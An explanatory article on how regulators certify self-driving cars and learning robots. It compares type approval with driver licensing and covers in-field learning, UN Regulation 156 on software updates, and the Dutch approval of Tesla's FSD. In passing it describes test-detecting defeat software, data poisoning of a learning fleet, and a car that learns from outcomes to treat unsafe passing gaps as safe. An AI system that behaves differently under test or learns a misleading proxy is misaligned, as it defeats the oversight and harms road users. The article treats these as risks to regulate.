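# Type approval versus individual licensing for autonomous systems that keep learning

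## What do type approval and licensing each certify?

Under type approval, a public authority certifies a product's design as meeting the rules before the product goes on sale. The approval covers every copy the manufacturer builds to that design. A licence permits a named holder to do a defined activity within limits, and the authority that grants it can renew, suspend or withdraw it. European authorities use both for road traffic, approving cars by design and licensing drivers individually.

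A self-driving car doesn't fit neatly under either type approval or individual licensing. The manufacturer sells it as a product, but it does the work of a driver, and its behaviour can change after the sale. Regulators have to decide whether approving a design can deal with such changes, or whether these machines need permission that expires and must be renewed, perhaps separately for each copy. Similar choices arise for medical software, factory machinery and AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions, such as buying goods or writing code, with little supervision. An ordinary car and its driver show most clearly what each kind of permission is for.

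### The car

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) sets the procedure for the car. The manufacturer applies to one approval authority in one member state and, if refused, may not submit the same design in another. The application includes a folder of data, drawings and photographs, complete enough for the authority to identify the type and run the procedure. The authority and its technical services (the testing laboratories it appoints) may also inspect any software and algorithms they consider necessary and ask how the manufacturer developed them.

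The laboratory then tests vehicles that are representative of the type. Where the rules give a range for a test condition, the testers may pick any value within it, which makes it harder to tune a car to one known number. Simulation can replace some physical tests if the manufacturer asks for it and the authority agrees. Before granting approval, the authority must also confirm that the factory has procedures for making vehicles that match the design. It must refuse approval if it finds that the design presents a serious risk to safety, even if the design meets every written requirement. RDW, the Dutch approval authority, issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for complete vehicles and components.

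For passenger cars, the whole-vehicle "type" depends on the manufacturer's company name and the design of the essential parts of the body structure. Cars of the same type that differ in their doors, axles or kind of engine are different "variants". Cars of the same variant that differ in mass, engine power, seating, noise or emissions are different "versions". None of these criteria concerns software, although individual systems in the car can need separate approvals with their own definitions of a type.

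After approval, the manufacturer must keep building copies that match the approved type, because approving a design is of little use if the factory then builds something else. This duty is called conformity of production. The authority takes samples at the manufacturer's premises and checks or tests them at least once every three years, unless a more specific rule sets another interval. If production no longer matches the approved type, the authority must either ensure that the manufacturer corrects it or withdraw the approval.

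The manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity for each car, declaring that it matches the approved type. Since July 2026, this certificate can be electronic only. The national office uses it to register the car and give it a number. Registration legally authorises one vehicle to enter traffic. Each car therefore gets its own permission, but this is based on the certificate, and in most cases no official has examined the car.

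The approval has no fixed expiry date. The manufacturer must report any change to the recorded details, and the authority decides whether to revise the documents, extend the approval (after further tests if needed) or require a new one. Seven years after a passenger car's documents were last updated, the authority checks that the type still meets the rules that apply to it, but doesn't have to repeat the tests. If an approval becomes invalid, the main effect is that further cars can't be sold or registered. Authorities use a separate power to order repairs or a recall for cars already on the road.

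### The driver

The European Union's current text on driver licensing is *Directive (EU) 2025/2205* (2025). Most of the national rules implementing it apply only from 26 November 2029, and a 2006 directive stays in force until then.

A driving licence is issued to a named person, who may hold only one. Applicants must pass a theory test and a test of skills and behaviour, and meet minimum standards of physical and mental fitness. The licence covers specific categories of vehicle. Category B, the ordinary car licence, covers vehicles of up to 3,500 kg with no more than eight passengers. Lorries and buses require further categories, which are open only to people who already have category B. A licence can also carry individual conditions. For example, a driver with a physical disability may be licensed to drive only adapted cars, and takes the test in one. New drivers are on probation for at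 least two years, with stricter rules on alcohol.

A car licence lasts 15 years and a lorry or bus licence five. To renew one under European law, the holder must still be medically fit and have a sufficient connection, normally residence, with the issuing country. For cars, a member state may accept a self-assessment form in place of a medical examination. The holder does not have to pass the driving test again under the European conditions, so the driving licence is a poor model of continuous re-examination.

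A driving licence matters mainly because authorities can suspend or withdraw it. They are to decide this case by case, based on the individual's conduct or fitness, and other member states must then refuse that person a new licence. In serious cases, a country may disqualify someone from driving on its territory indefinitely. Withdrawing a licence affects only that driver, not others who passed the same test, whereas withdrawing a type approval affects a whole design, regardless of how any single car has behaved.

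### Self-certification in the United States

The United States licenses drivers but does not type-approve cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes federal safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. In *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026), a handbook for newcomers to the industry, NHTSA says that it does not certify any vehicles. The law requires manufacturers to take "reasonable care" and to report and remedy any noncompliance or safety defect, with civil penalties of up to $27,168 per violation. The American Automotive Policy Council, an industry body, calls the term "self-certification" misleading because the authorities test vehicles already on sale and require manufacturers to report problems promptly. That is a fair point about enforcement, but European authorities still check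 vehicles before sale, while American authorities check them afterwards. The difference matters for unusual designs. NHTSA now holds that its test procedures govern only its own compliance testing, reversing a position it took in a 2016 letter to Google, so a manufacturer may certify a novel vehicle on which the agency could not run those tests.

### What each one takes for granted

Type approval makes sense only if all copies of a product leave the factory alike and stay alike in the respects that matter for safety. The tests must also sample those respects, so that a product that performs well in the laboratory will perform well on the road.

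The assumption that new copies match the approved type is the best protected of these, because factory checks test it. It is stronger for software than for steel parts, since a digital copy can be exact.

Even conventional cars of the same type don't stay exactly alike. Brakes wear, owners fit new parts, and after ten years two cars of one type may stop in quite different distances. Type approval still works because wear is gradual and mostly predictable, and because European countries also require periodic roadworthiness tests, so the system checks individual cars as well as designs. But inspectors look for deterioration from a known condition, not for whether the car has started to do something new.

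A handful of tests can show how a product will perform over years of use if it responds in a regular way. Metal that folds safely at one speed will probably fold in much the same way at a slightly lower one. But manufacturers can deliberately make test results misleading, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and cut exhaust pollution only while it lasted. The European Union now forbids manufacturers from designing vehicles that alter their performance during tests and would break the rules in normal use.

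Licensing, unlike type approval, assumes that holders differ from one another and change over time. Their eyesight fails, their habits get worse, and some start to drink. An authority therefore has to examine each applicant, because it couldn't approve every eighteen-year-old on the basis of testing one, and it has to keep the power to revoke permission later.

Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) describe the same contrast in general terms in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*. Society certifies tools to work within set parameters, given proper care, and certifies people in positions of responsibility by examining their understanding and skill, possibly continuously. They then ask what could serve this purpose for a system with no human directly in control.

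### A product that does the driver's job

On the road, such a system is called an automated driving system (ADS). It is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within set conditions. The task includes steering, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

Much of what manufacturers sell today falls short of this. In 2026 RDW approved Tesla's FSD Supervised, at first for the Netherlands alone, after examining it for more than a year and a half on its test track and public roads. Despite the name (FSD stands for "Full Self-Driving"), RDW classes it as driver assistance, which means the driver must watch the road throughout, be ready to take the wheel and remain responsible. The case therefore keeps the old division, in which type approval certifies the equipment and a licence certifies the person supervising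 it.

When an ADS drives, no licensed person is performing the task. In *Model Driverless Car Regulations After Drug Approval Process, AI Ethics Experts Argue*, Rea (2017) reported the philosopher Alex John London's observation that road safety rests on regulating the mechanics of vehicles and licensing drivers, and that self-driving cars had "no comparable system". London and fellow philosopher David Danks proposed borrowing from the approval process for medicines. A system would begin in simulation, move to limited road use with trained human co-pilots, then to monitored operation under permits, with restrictions easing as it met its performance goals.

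Regulators have since filled much of the gap, mostly by extending type approval. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) created a type approval for the ADS of fully automated vehicles, and UN Regulation No. 185, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as adopted that June, does so at international level. The Commission's definitions apply a standard for drivers to equipment, since a risk is "unreasonable" if the overall danger to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The meaning of "type" changes as well. Vehicles belong to the same type with regard to the ADS only if they share the essential design of that system and the vehicle features that significantly influence its performance, so two cars with identical bodies can be of different types if their driving systems differ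 in essential design.

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed it. These may include the kinds of road, the area, the weather, the time of day and the speed. A shuttle might be permitted to operate only in one business district in daylight. The domain serves some of the same purposes as the categories on a driving licence, but the manufacturer proposes it, whereas legislators draw up the licence categories.

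Tests alone can't show whether an ADS is safe within its domain, because traffic produces far more situations than any authority could stage. The Commission accepted this in 2022, when it required manufacturers to supplement the tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Manufacturers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes a UN proposal for worldwide rules that would require both a safety case for the entire driving task and monitoring after the vehicles enter service. An authority that approves a system on this basis is accepting the manufacturer's reasoning about untested situations as well as the test results.

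In what follows, a unit is one physical vehicle or robot, or one running copy of an AI agent with its own memory. Each human driver is one person, but a fleet of a thousand robotaxis with the same hardware and software is a thousand units and, on the day of release, arguably only one driver. This makes the argument for type approval stronger than it is for conventional cars, because one thorough examination can cover the whole fleet. It also weakens the case for suspending units one at a time. If a robotaxi hits a cyclist because its software misjudges bicycles, grounding that one car leaves 999 others with the same fault. Licensing each unit becomes worthwhile only when the units start to differ in how they drive.

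### Approving one vehicle is not licensing it

European law already has a confusingly named procedure, individual vehicle approval, which lets an authority certify a particular vehicle, "whether unique or not", instead of a type. The owner, the manufacturer, the manufacturer's representative or the importer can apply. The authority is not allowed to carry out destructive tests, because there may be only one such vehicle, and it works from information that the applicant supplies. Manufacturers can use this route, for example, for prototypes on a specific road-test programme. The European Commission also opened it to the ADS of some special vehicles, such as those built mainly for ports, quarries and airports.

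Individual approval of a single vehicle is still a one-time check of its design. The certificate has no renewal date, and the authority that issues it does not keep a record of how the vehicle later behaves in traffic. A home-built sports car can hold an individual approval for decades, but it still needs a licensed human driver. Individual licensing of autonomous systems would mean examining how each unit drives, giving it permission for a limited time, and being able to suspend it while others of the same design keep operating.

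## How can a system's behaviour change after it is sold?

Whether a fleet needs one permission or one for each vehicle depends on how its behaviour changes after the sale. The developer may retrain the driving model at its own site and send the new version to every vehicle. The system may instead learn while in use, without anyone releasing a new version. This in-field learning can spread across the fleet or stay on the vehicle where it happened. Driving can also get worse while the software stays the same, because the roads have changed or because vehicle parts have worn out, broken or been altered slightly during servicing.

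| Change | Assumption of type approval that fails | Do copies still match one another? | Who is likely to notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining and a fleet-wide update | The product in use is the one the authority tested | Yes, once every unit has the update | The developer, before release |
| In-field learning shared across a fleet | The product in use is the one the authority tested | Roughly | The developer, if it watches the shared model |
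| In-field learning on one unit | Copies that start alike stay alike | No | The people around that unit |
| Unchanged software in a changed world | The tests represent conditions on the road | Yes | Whoever compares incidents across the fleet |
| Wear, damage and repair | Copies that start alike stay alike | The software does, the hardware doesn't | The owner, a garage or a vehicle inspector |

### Retraining

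Much of type approval still works after retraining, because every vehicle still runs the same software after the update. That software is no longer the version the authority examined, but the developer knows when it changed and can test the new version before any vehicle uses it.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge how much a little retraining changes a system's behaviour. A neural network uses many of the same numerical settings, called weights, to respond to different situations, so a developer who adds night-time pictures of pedestrians to the training data may also change how the car treats cyclists at noon. Changing one component can also affect how others behave. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), by the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental think tank, discusses automated braking that depends on AI to detect hazards. If the detector changes, the original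 certification of the brakes no longer covers the combination on the road.

A bad update is especially dangerous because every vehicle receives it. Drawing on work by Koopman and Widen, ITF warns that an update may lead to a cluster of crashes with a common cause. A forecast that treats failures as random and independent would not predict such a cluster.

*Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* recommends that AI software updates not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted the text in June 2024. It is only guidance. It was originally called a resolution, but the title was changed to reflect how mature the text was.

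### Learning in the field

A system that learns in the field is never released in a final form. Researchers from Tsinghua University, Infinigence AI and AgiBot have presented a training method in which 96 real robots learn from one another's successes instead of relying mainly on human demonstrations, according to the French robotics news site Le Fil Robotique (*Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre*, 2026).

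Pooling experience like this can lead to retraining or to in-field learning. With retraining, engineers might collect a month of experience, train a model on it, test the result and release it under a new version number. With in-field learning, each lesson passes straight into the model that the whole fleet is using, so the fleet an authority examines on Monday will have changed slightly by Friday. The robots still resemble one another, apart from differences caused by the delay before a lesson reaches each of them, but an authority that relies on version numbers has no record of the changes to check.

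When copies of a system learn separately and don't share what they learn, they begin to behave differently. This can be useful because no two workplaces are identical. Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026) describes a company developing robots that workers can train by showing them a task, watching the attempt and correcting it on the spot. The company wants to spare factories from having to call in a specialist programmer whenever production changes. Two such robots from the same batch could behave quite differently after a week of training by different workers. Conformity checks at the robot maker's plant wouldn't catch this, because the robots matched when they left. The people working beside a robot are most likely to notice, but they may have no other unit to compare it with.

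A robot can learn without any change to its model's weights. *Apprentissage par l'expérience physique* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026) describes LEXP, a framework that lets a general-purpose AI model get better at handling objects in this way by combining a planner with a module that interprets records of what the robot did. An inspector who compared the model file on such a robot with the approved one would find them identical, although the robot had learned to work differently. AI agents that keep a memory can also change their behaviour while the model file stays the same.

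These robots are research systems and a product in development. It is unclear whether any robot already at work, or any car on the road, learns individually in this sense. Ordinary engine controllers have long stored small corrections for the particular engine they run, but the manufacturer sets the limits of these corrections in advance, and the controllers don't acquire new behaviour.

### The UN group's position

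According to a UN text summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, learning in the parts of a car that matter to type approval "does not occur as incremental training in the field". Retraining results in a new version, which needs fresh validation, verification and assessment before the manufacturer delivers it as a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156. The summary has no author or date, but the uses of AI it lists closely match those in a draft reference document on AI in regulated safety systems from the World Forum's working group on AI.

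That document is still a draft. In June 2026 the World Forum gave the group another year, with a formal version due in June 2027, and by late August the group was discussing a new structure for the text, as GlobalAutoRegs records. The group's drafting guidance calls for conceptual language without prescriptive detail, so even the finished document is unlikely to ban in-field learning. "Does not occur" describes manufacturers' current practice, which could change.

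According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the same guidance puts the trade associations of carmakers (OICA) and parts suppliers (CLEPA) in charge of the section on AI's uses and benefits. A description of current practice would naturally belong in that section. The associations know what their members build, but they also benefit if regulators believe that products don't change after approval.

Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021) proposed no design requirements for AI on the grounds that it is just software. A UN working party discussed the paper that year. Before the meeting ran out of time, the expert from CLEPA, the suppliers' association, replied that regulators still had issues to address, including continuous learning on individual vehicles as opposed to the fleet.

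The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, was stricter. Slides by FIA (2021) include the rule "Self-learning functions in operation not allowed". When the working party discussed FIA's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the expert from OICA, the carmakers' association, asked why the FIA also preferred narrow, task-specific AI. The FIA answered that this was a conservative position. The two agreed on learning in operation, and the OICA expert accepted that a new version of AI software relevant to a type approval itself needs approval.

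ITF describes almost the opposite situation. Its report, which grew out of a roundtable in January 2023, calls the AI code in automated vehicles "neither stable nor fixed". The code may substantially rewrite itself after certification, ITF argues, and the certificate then refers to a system that no longer exists. Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, argue along similar lines that a one-time approval can't capture the changes in systems that learn and adapt over time. (One of them is David Danks, who earlier proposed approving driverless cars in stages, like medicines.)

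The argument is sound for any system that keeps learning. But a developer can fix a network's weights before shipping it, and the network then learns nothing from the road unless some other part of the system stores experience. Aviation regulators similarly distinguish systems that have already learned from those that are still learning. ITF's passage on self-rewriting code names no vehicle that has it, and the carmakers' statements suggest that their cars don't. For now, the UN description probably fits approved cars better than ITF's warning, which fits the new robots.

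### Why developers keep learning out of the field

One reason is that a network can lose old skills as it gains new ones, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the current examples, and earlier examples do not affect it unless the developer mixes them in. Suppose *g*<sub>A</sub> and *g*<sub>B</sub> are the directions in which the errors on an old task A and a new task B rise fastest. A small step of size η that improves B changes the error on A by about −η(*g*<sub>A</sub> · *g*<sub>B</sub>). If the two directions conflict, the product in brackets is negative and the error on A rises. A car that learns to drive on snow over the winter might become worse at judging gaps on a dry roundabout.

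A system can also forget earlier learning when its developer retrains it. This may be why Canada's *Comments on AI-09-06 (Consolidated reference document)* (2026) asked the UN group to add "regression or catastrophic forgetting" to its risks, even though the group was writing about cars that don't learn on the road. A developer that retrains a system can rerun the old tests and hold back a version that fails them, but a car that learns on its own starts using what it has learned without that check.

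Le Fil Robotique's *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) describes an AI agent that learns from its own experience with a physical robot. The agent, which runs on a model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, explores with the robot and writes code to control it, then runs the code, corrects it based on the results and uses it. It keeps a memory of its experience and a library of finished programs, and both guide its later exploration. Its average success rate was 91.1% on eight real-world manipulation tasks and 84.4% on 42 tasks from the RoboDojo benchmark.

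That is a strong result for a machine that writes its own controls, but it still means about one failure in eleven on the real tasks. That rate might be acceptable in a warehouse but not on a public road. The average also doesn't show whether the robot forgot anything. To measure forgetting, an experimenter would test task A, teach task B and then test A again. If success on A fell from 95% to 80%, learning B would have reduced it by 15 percentage points. Storing each skill as a separate program should help, because adding a program needn't alter the old ones. However, the agent could still pick the wrong program or revise one that other tasks depend on.

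Developers also have less control over what a system learns from in the field. The UN group's April 2026 risk descriptions, as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, include data poisoning, where someone deliberately feeds a system bad examples. For instance, teenagers who kept jumping in front of a delivery robot might teach it to stop for every teenager or for none. If the robots in a fleet share what they learn, bad behaviour learned by one can spread to all the others.

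Honestly collected data can also mislead. The ITF worries about companies that test mainly in a neighbourhood where operating is cheap and then deploy elsewhere. A single car learning from its owner's commute would experience a far narrower range of conditions. It would also learn from outcomes, and serious accidents are rare. A car that passes cyclists too closely will nearly always avoid a collision, so if it counts every trip without one as a success, it will learn over many trips to treat the gap as safe.

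A driving system that learns continuously is hard to test because it has changed by the time the results are in. Testers could freeze a copy, but their results would describe only that copy. ITF notes that machine-learning systems may respond differently even to the same sensor inputs, so testers may need many runs to characterise a system that isn't learning. If it also learns between runs, they will struggle to tell chance variation from the effects of learning.

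A system that does not learn in the field repeats a known mistake on every vehicle until the next release, while one that does might correct itself the same day. For a parcel-sorting robot, quick correction may well matter more than a clean test record. The balance is different on a public road, where a system that learns the wrong thing can kill someone who never agreed to the risk.

### When the software stays the same

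Even if a system's software is frozen and every copy still matches the approved design, every copy may start to make mistakes because the roads change. For example, cities repaint their bus lanes, and new kinds of vehicle appear. The UN group's risk descriptions use two standard terms for this. Distribution shift means that a system meets situations in different proportions from those in its training data, or meets some that the data didn't include. Concept drift means that the right response to a familiar sight has changed, as when a country alters who has priority at a junction.

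Automated vehicles can cause some of these changes themselves because, as ITF points out, they and other road users influence one another's behaviour. Pedestrians who learn that robotaxis always stop may start stepping out in front of them. The robotaxis would then face pedestrian behaviour that was rare when the authority tested them.

This sort of decline is easy to miss because nobody has altered the product, so engineers have no release to check and the manufacturer has no modification to report. The evidence is a small rise in incidents scattered over many vehicles. ITF recommends that authorities require reports of safety-relevant incidents, along with the distances driven and the environments where the vehicles operated. Without the distances, a rise from five incidents a month to ten could mean that the system is getting worse or only that the fleet has doubled.

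The people and procedures meant to notice such changes can also become less reliable. UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* lists "process drift" among the risks present throughout a system's life, and Canada wanted the text to mention that safety processes can degrade over time. For example, a company may have its analysts read every incident report in the first year but only a sample by the third.

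Unlike changes in traffic, wear and damage make units differ from one another. In a car driven by a person, a knock that turns a camera by one degree might disable a parking aid. In a self-driving car, the same knock could shift the apparent position of a pedestrian 50 metres away by nearly 90 centimetres, which is enough for the unchanged software to place someone standing in the road on the pavement.

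A proposed amendment to a UN regulation, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, would clarify that cameras, radar units and similar sensors are allowed to be damaged, misaligned or broken after an impact test, provided that basic braking and steering still work. This would apply to sensors for both driver assistance and automated driving. A human could drive such a car home, but an automated system would first have to detect that its own sensors were faulty.

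Repairs carry a similar risk. ITF cautions that a new sensor, such as a lidar unit (which measures distance with laser light), may interact with AI software in unexpected and possibly unsafe ways. A car's self-checks will probably detect a dead camera more easily than a slightly crooked one, so a mechanic or an inspector may have to find the crooked one.

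## What happens to a vehicle's approval when its software is updated?

*UN Regulation No. 156*, in force since January 2021, sets the rules a manufacturer must follow to send out a retrained driving model. An authority approves the manufacturer's process for handling updates, and the manufacturer then determines which updates must go back to an authority.

The European Union made the regulation compulsory in stages. It has applied since July 2022 to new vehicle types whose manufacturers send out updates that affect approved characteristics, and since July 2024 to new types generally, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* (2026), by the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), the British approval authority.

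### Approving the manufacturer's process

The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system, the process it uses to assess, record and deliver updates. It must document the system, sign a declaration that the necessary processes exist and show the authority that they meet the requirements. VCA calls this a very different approach from conventional regulations, because its staff audit an organisation and interview the people involved.

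The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can check compliance at any time and withdraw the certificate. It therefore resembles a renewable licence, but a company holds it, and it covers updating cars rather than driving them. If the certificate expires, existing vehicle approvals remain valid.

The manufacturer also needs a type approval for the way its vehicles receive updates, and the authority or its technical service tests a vehicle before granting it. A "type" can be broad here, covering all of a manufacturer's vehicles that use the same technical solution for updates (Zastrow, 2021, *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System*). At the time, Zastrow worked for the carmaker Stellantis and chaired the technical committee of OICA, the carmakers' association.

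For each update, the manufacturer must identify the vehicles that should receive it, check that it is compatible with their last known hardware and software, and find which other systems depend on the part being changed. The manufacturer must then assess whether the update affects any approved system, adds or changes functions, or affects anything else the vehicle needs to operate safely. It records the answers, including whether it asked an authority for approval, and must confirm that the update passed its tests.

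### Delivering the update

The manufacturer must protect updates against tampering before and during delivery. If an over-the-air update fails halfway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. An update may begin only if the vehicle has enough power to finish it and to recover from a failure. If installing an update while driving could be dangerous, the manufacturer must make sure nobody can drive the vehicle during installation. Some updates need skilled work, such as recalibrating a sensor, and can go ahead only when a qualified person is present or in control.

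Before installation, the user must be able to find out what the update is for, what it changes, how long it will take and which functions won't work while it runs. Afterwards, the user must be able to find out whether it succeeded. The regulation doesn't require the user's consent or specify how detailed the description of a change in the vehicle's behaviour should be. "Improved detection of cyclists" might well be enough, although a driver wouldn't learn from it that the car will now brake sooner.

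### A number for the approved software

Inspectors need a way to tell which software a car should have. The regulation provides for an identifier called the RXSWIN (RX Software Identification Number), where X stands for the number of another UN regulation. Steering comes under Regulation No. 79, for example, so a car's R79SWIN identifies the software relevant to its steering approval. An inspector can read the number through the car's standard diagnostic port, and the manufacturer must protect it from unauthorised changes.

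In Zastrow's example, a car has the software number R79SWIN 0023, and the manufacturer develops new software that affects compliance with the steering rules. The authority extends the steering approval, and the new software gets the number 0024. The manufacturer informs the approval authorities that cars already registered may receive 0024 too. At a periodic inspection, an official can then check whether a car's software is authorised.

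The RXSWIN has to change only if the new software leads to an extension or a new approval. If the manufacturer decides that a retrained model has no effect on an approval, cars with the old and new models can show the same RXSWIN, and an inspector who reads only that number would miss the difference. The manufacturer's register would still distinguish them, because it lists software versions and data such as checksums for detecting altered files.

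In-field learning fits the scheme badly. The regulation defines an update as "a package used to upgrade software to a new version", but a car that learned from its own journeys would receive no package. Its stored software might no longer match the manufacturer's checksums, so a check could reveal a change, but only after it had happened.

### Three possible outcomes

| Effect of the update | Example | Who decides? | What does the authority see? | RXSWIN |
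|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on the approval | A fix to the music player | The manufacturer | Nothing at the time, but it can inspect the records later | Stays the same |
| Extension of the approval | A retrained model that makes the car brake earlier | The authority, once the manufacturer reports the change | The revised documents and any further tests it requires | Changes |
| New approval | An update that turns driver assistance into automated driving | The authority | A new application | Changes |

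Suppose engineers fix a fault that makes the music player skip. The manufacturer checks whether the player shares software with anything an approval covers, because the same program might also play the seat-belt warning. If the player shares no such software, the manufacturer records its reasoning, tests the fix and sends it out without notifying the authority.

Suppose the manufacturer retrains the car's perception model on more pictures of cyclists at dusk, and this makes automatic emergency braking begin 0.3 seconds earlier. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 4.2 metres in that time, so the update could prevent some collisions. It could also cause others if the car now brakes for shadows with a lorry close behind.

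UN Regulation No. 152 sets separate rules for automatic emergency braking. The manufacturer must consider whether the old test results still cover the updated car. They probably don't, because the car now brakes at a different moment, so the manufacturer should report the change even if it thinks the new timing is better. The authority can ask for a further test report before extending the approval.

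An update that changed the same car from assisting a driver to driving itself would have to satisfy separate rules for automated driving, now found in UN Regulation No. 185. Extending the car's braking approval would not be enough.

A retrained model that produces the same results as before in every official test is a harder case. Retraining may have changed how the car responds to situations the tests don't include, such as a cyclist carrying a ladder, but the manufacturer could reasonably argue that the test results still cover the vehicle. Regulation No. 156 sets no numerical threshold for how much behaviour must change before an approval is affected, so much depends on how widely the manufacturer tests and how honestly it interprets the results.

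### Cars already on the road

Type approval law mainly governs which vehicles a manufacturer may sell. National registration law governs whether a particular car may stay on the road, so an authority can extend an approval to cover new software without settling whether cars already registered may install it. In 2021, Zastrow listed this as an open point and called for countries to harmonise their laws so that registered cars could receive updates relevant to approval.

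A car model might be approved in one country and have 100,000 cars registered in ten others. If the manufacturer obtains an extension of the approval for new braking software, one country might accept the extension as sufficient, while another might require an amendment to the owner's registration certificate. Owners of technically identical cars might then not all be free to install the same update.

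The problem was still on the UN's agenda in November 2025. According to an action plan summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, Regulation No. 156 needs administrative arrangements for showing that vehicles comply at specific points in time, not only when they go on the market. The plan proposed numbering approval extensions in a way that accounts for software updates.

France followed in April 2026 with a proposal to amend a long list of UN regulations, including those on brakes, steering and driver assistance. It would let manufacturers apply for new approvals that distinguish the software for registered vehicles from the software for new ones, without repeating tests. This would help when a ten-year-old car needs a safety fix but lacks the hardware to run software written for this year's model.

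The French proposal also covers models no longer in production. Currently, a manufacturer that completely stops making an approved type must notify the authority, which marks the approval "production discontinued". But those cars may need updates for another fifteen years. Under the proposal, production would not count as discontinued while the manufacturer was seeking approval extensions for updates to registered vehicles. A version of the text reached the UN working party on automated vehicles in May, and remains a proposal.

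### The 2026 revision

GlobalAutoRegs records that the UN's World Forum adopted a revised set of requirements, known as the 01 series of amendments, by 42 votes to none. The Art of Service, a compliance website, gives 4 June 2026 as the date they came into force and mentions a transitional date of 1 September 2030. Because manufacturers may have to change their management systems to comply, a proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* would have each certificate name the series it was issued under.

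The original text applied several requirements only "where a vehicle type uses RXSWIN", which left room for manufacturers to do without the number. In 2026 it was still unclear how far the revision closes that gap, and NTSEL, a Japanese vehicle-testing laboratory, submitted questions about it in March. Under the interpretation in another paper, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, the revision requires an RXSWIN for every approval assessed when a manufacturer updates registered vehicles, except for systems the manufacturer does not plan to update.

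That interpretation would make inspections more useful, since an official could check the brakes, steering and driver assistance separately. But the same paper also proposes deleting the original requirement that manufacturers that don't store RXSWINs on the vehicle declare their software versions to the authority and revise the declaration whenever those versions change. The paper argues that manufacturers will now declare versions under each regulation anyway. If those declarations are less frequent, authorities will lose one of the few routine signs that a manufacturer has changed something without seeking an extension.

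### Tesla in the Netherlands

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026. The case shows how an authority handles software that does much of the driving and keeps changing. The relevant UN rules, in Regulation No. 171, cover driver assistance systems that control the car under a driver's supervision. However, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) told RDW in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the system appeared to go beyond even the forthcoming amendments to that regulation.

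Article 39 of the EU's type approval regulation lets a country grant an exemption for technology that doesn't fit the existing rules. Basenor's *FSD in Europe* (2026) says the Tesla approval was granted this way. The approval was provisional, and to extend it across the EU, the Dutch regulator RDW had to apply to the European Commission, with all the member states voting on the application. Until then, each country could decide whether to recognise the Dutch decision.

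RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June 2026, describes more than 3,000 hours of testing, including over 1,000 test runs. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe, and compared cars using it with recent Teslas that didn't have it. Its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. RDW won't publish everything, because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval, so outsiders can't fully check the agency's conclusion.

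This became a political issue when Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). He denied that RDW had based its decision on those statistics, Sterling reported in *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*. RDW's account of its own tests supports him, but RDW's confidentiality makes the dispute hard to settle.

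RDW also stressed that European and American Teslas run different versions of the software, whose functions are not directly comparable. A good or bad record in the United States is therefore limited evidence about the European system. For the same reason, Tesla can't assume that the Dutch approval covers a version released to American customers.

After approval, Tesla has to report safety-critical incidents and submit performance reports, ordinarily at least once a year (Electrek, 2026). RDW has temporarily increased the reporting to once a month. By June, nearly 40,000 cars with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", in RDW's words. That is reassuring about frequent, obvious failures, but the distance is too short to learn much about deaths. If ordinary driving led to one fatal crash every 200 million kilometres, the expected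 number of fatal crashes in 24 million kilometres would be only 0.12.

The first well-documented change came in November. Drivers had been able to let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, and RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce this to 10%. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) reports in *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) that the setting now also returns to zero each time the car starts. The update renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW found no harmful or unexpected effects on how the car drives and decided that the approval documents didn't need amending. It informed nine other countries that had accepted its approval.

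The update reduced how far the car may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. The car now behaves quite differently on an empty road, but its approval stayed the same. This makes sense if the lower speeds were already within the range RDW had examined. RDW assessed the update before drivers received it, so the manufacturer did not decide alone that the change was unimportant.

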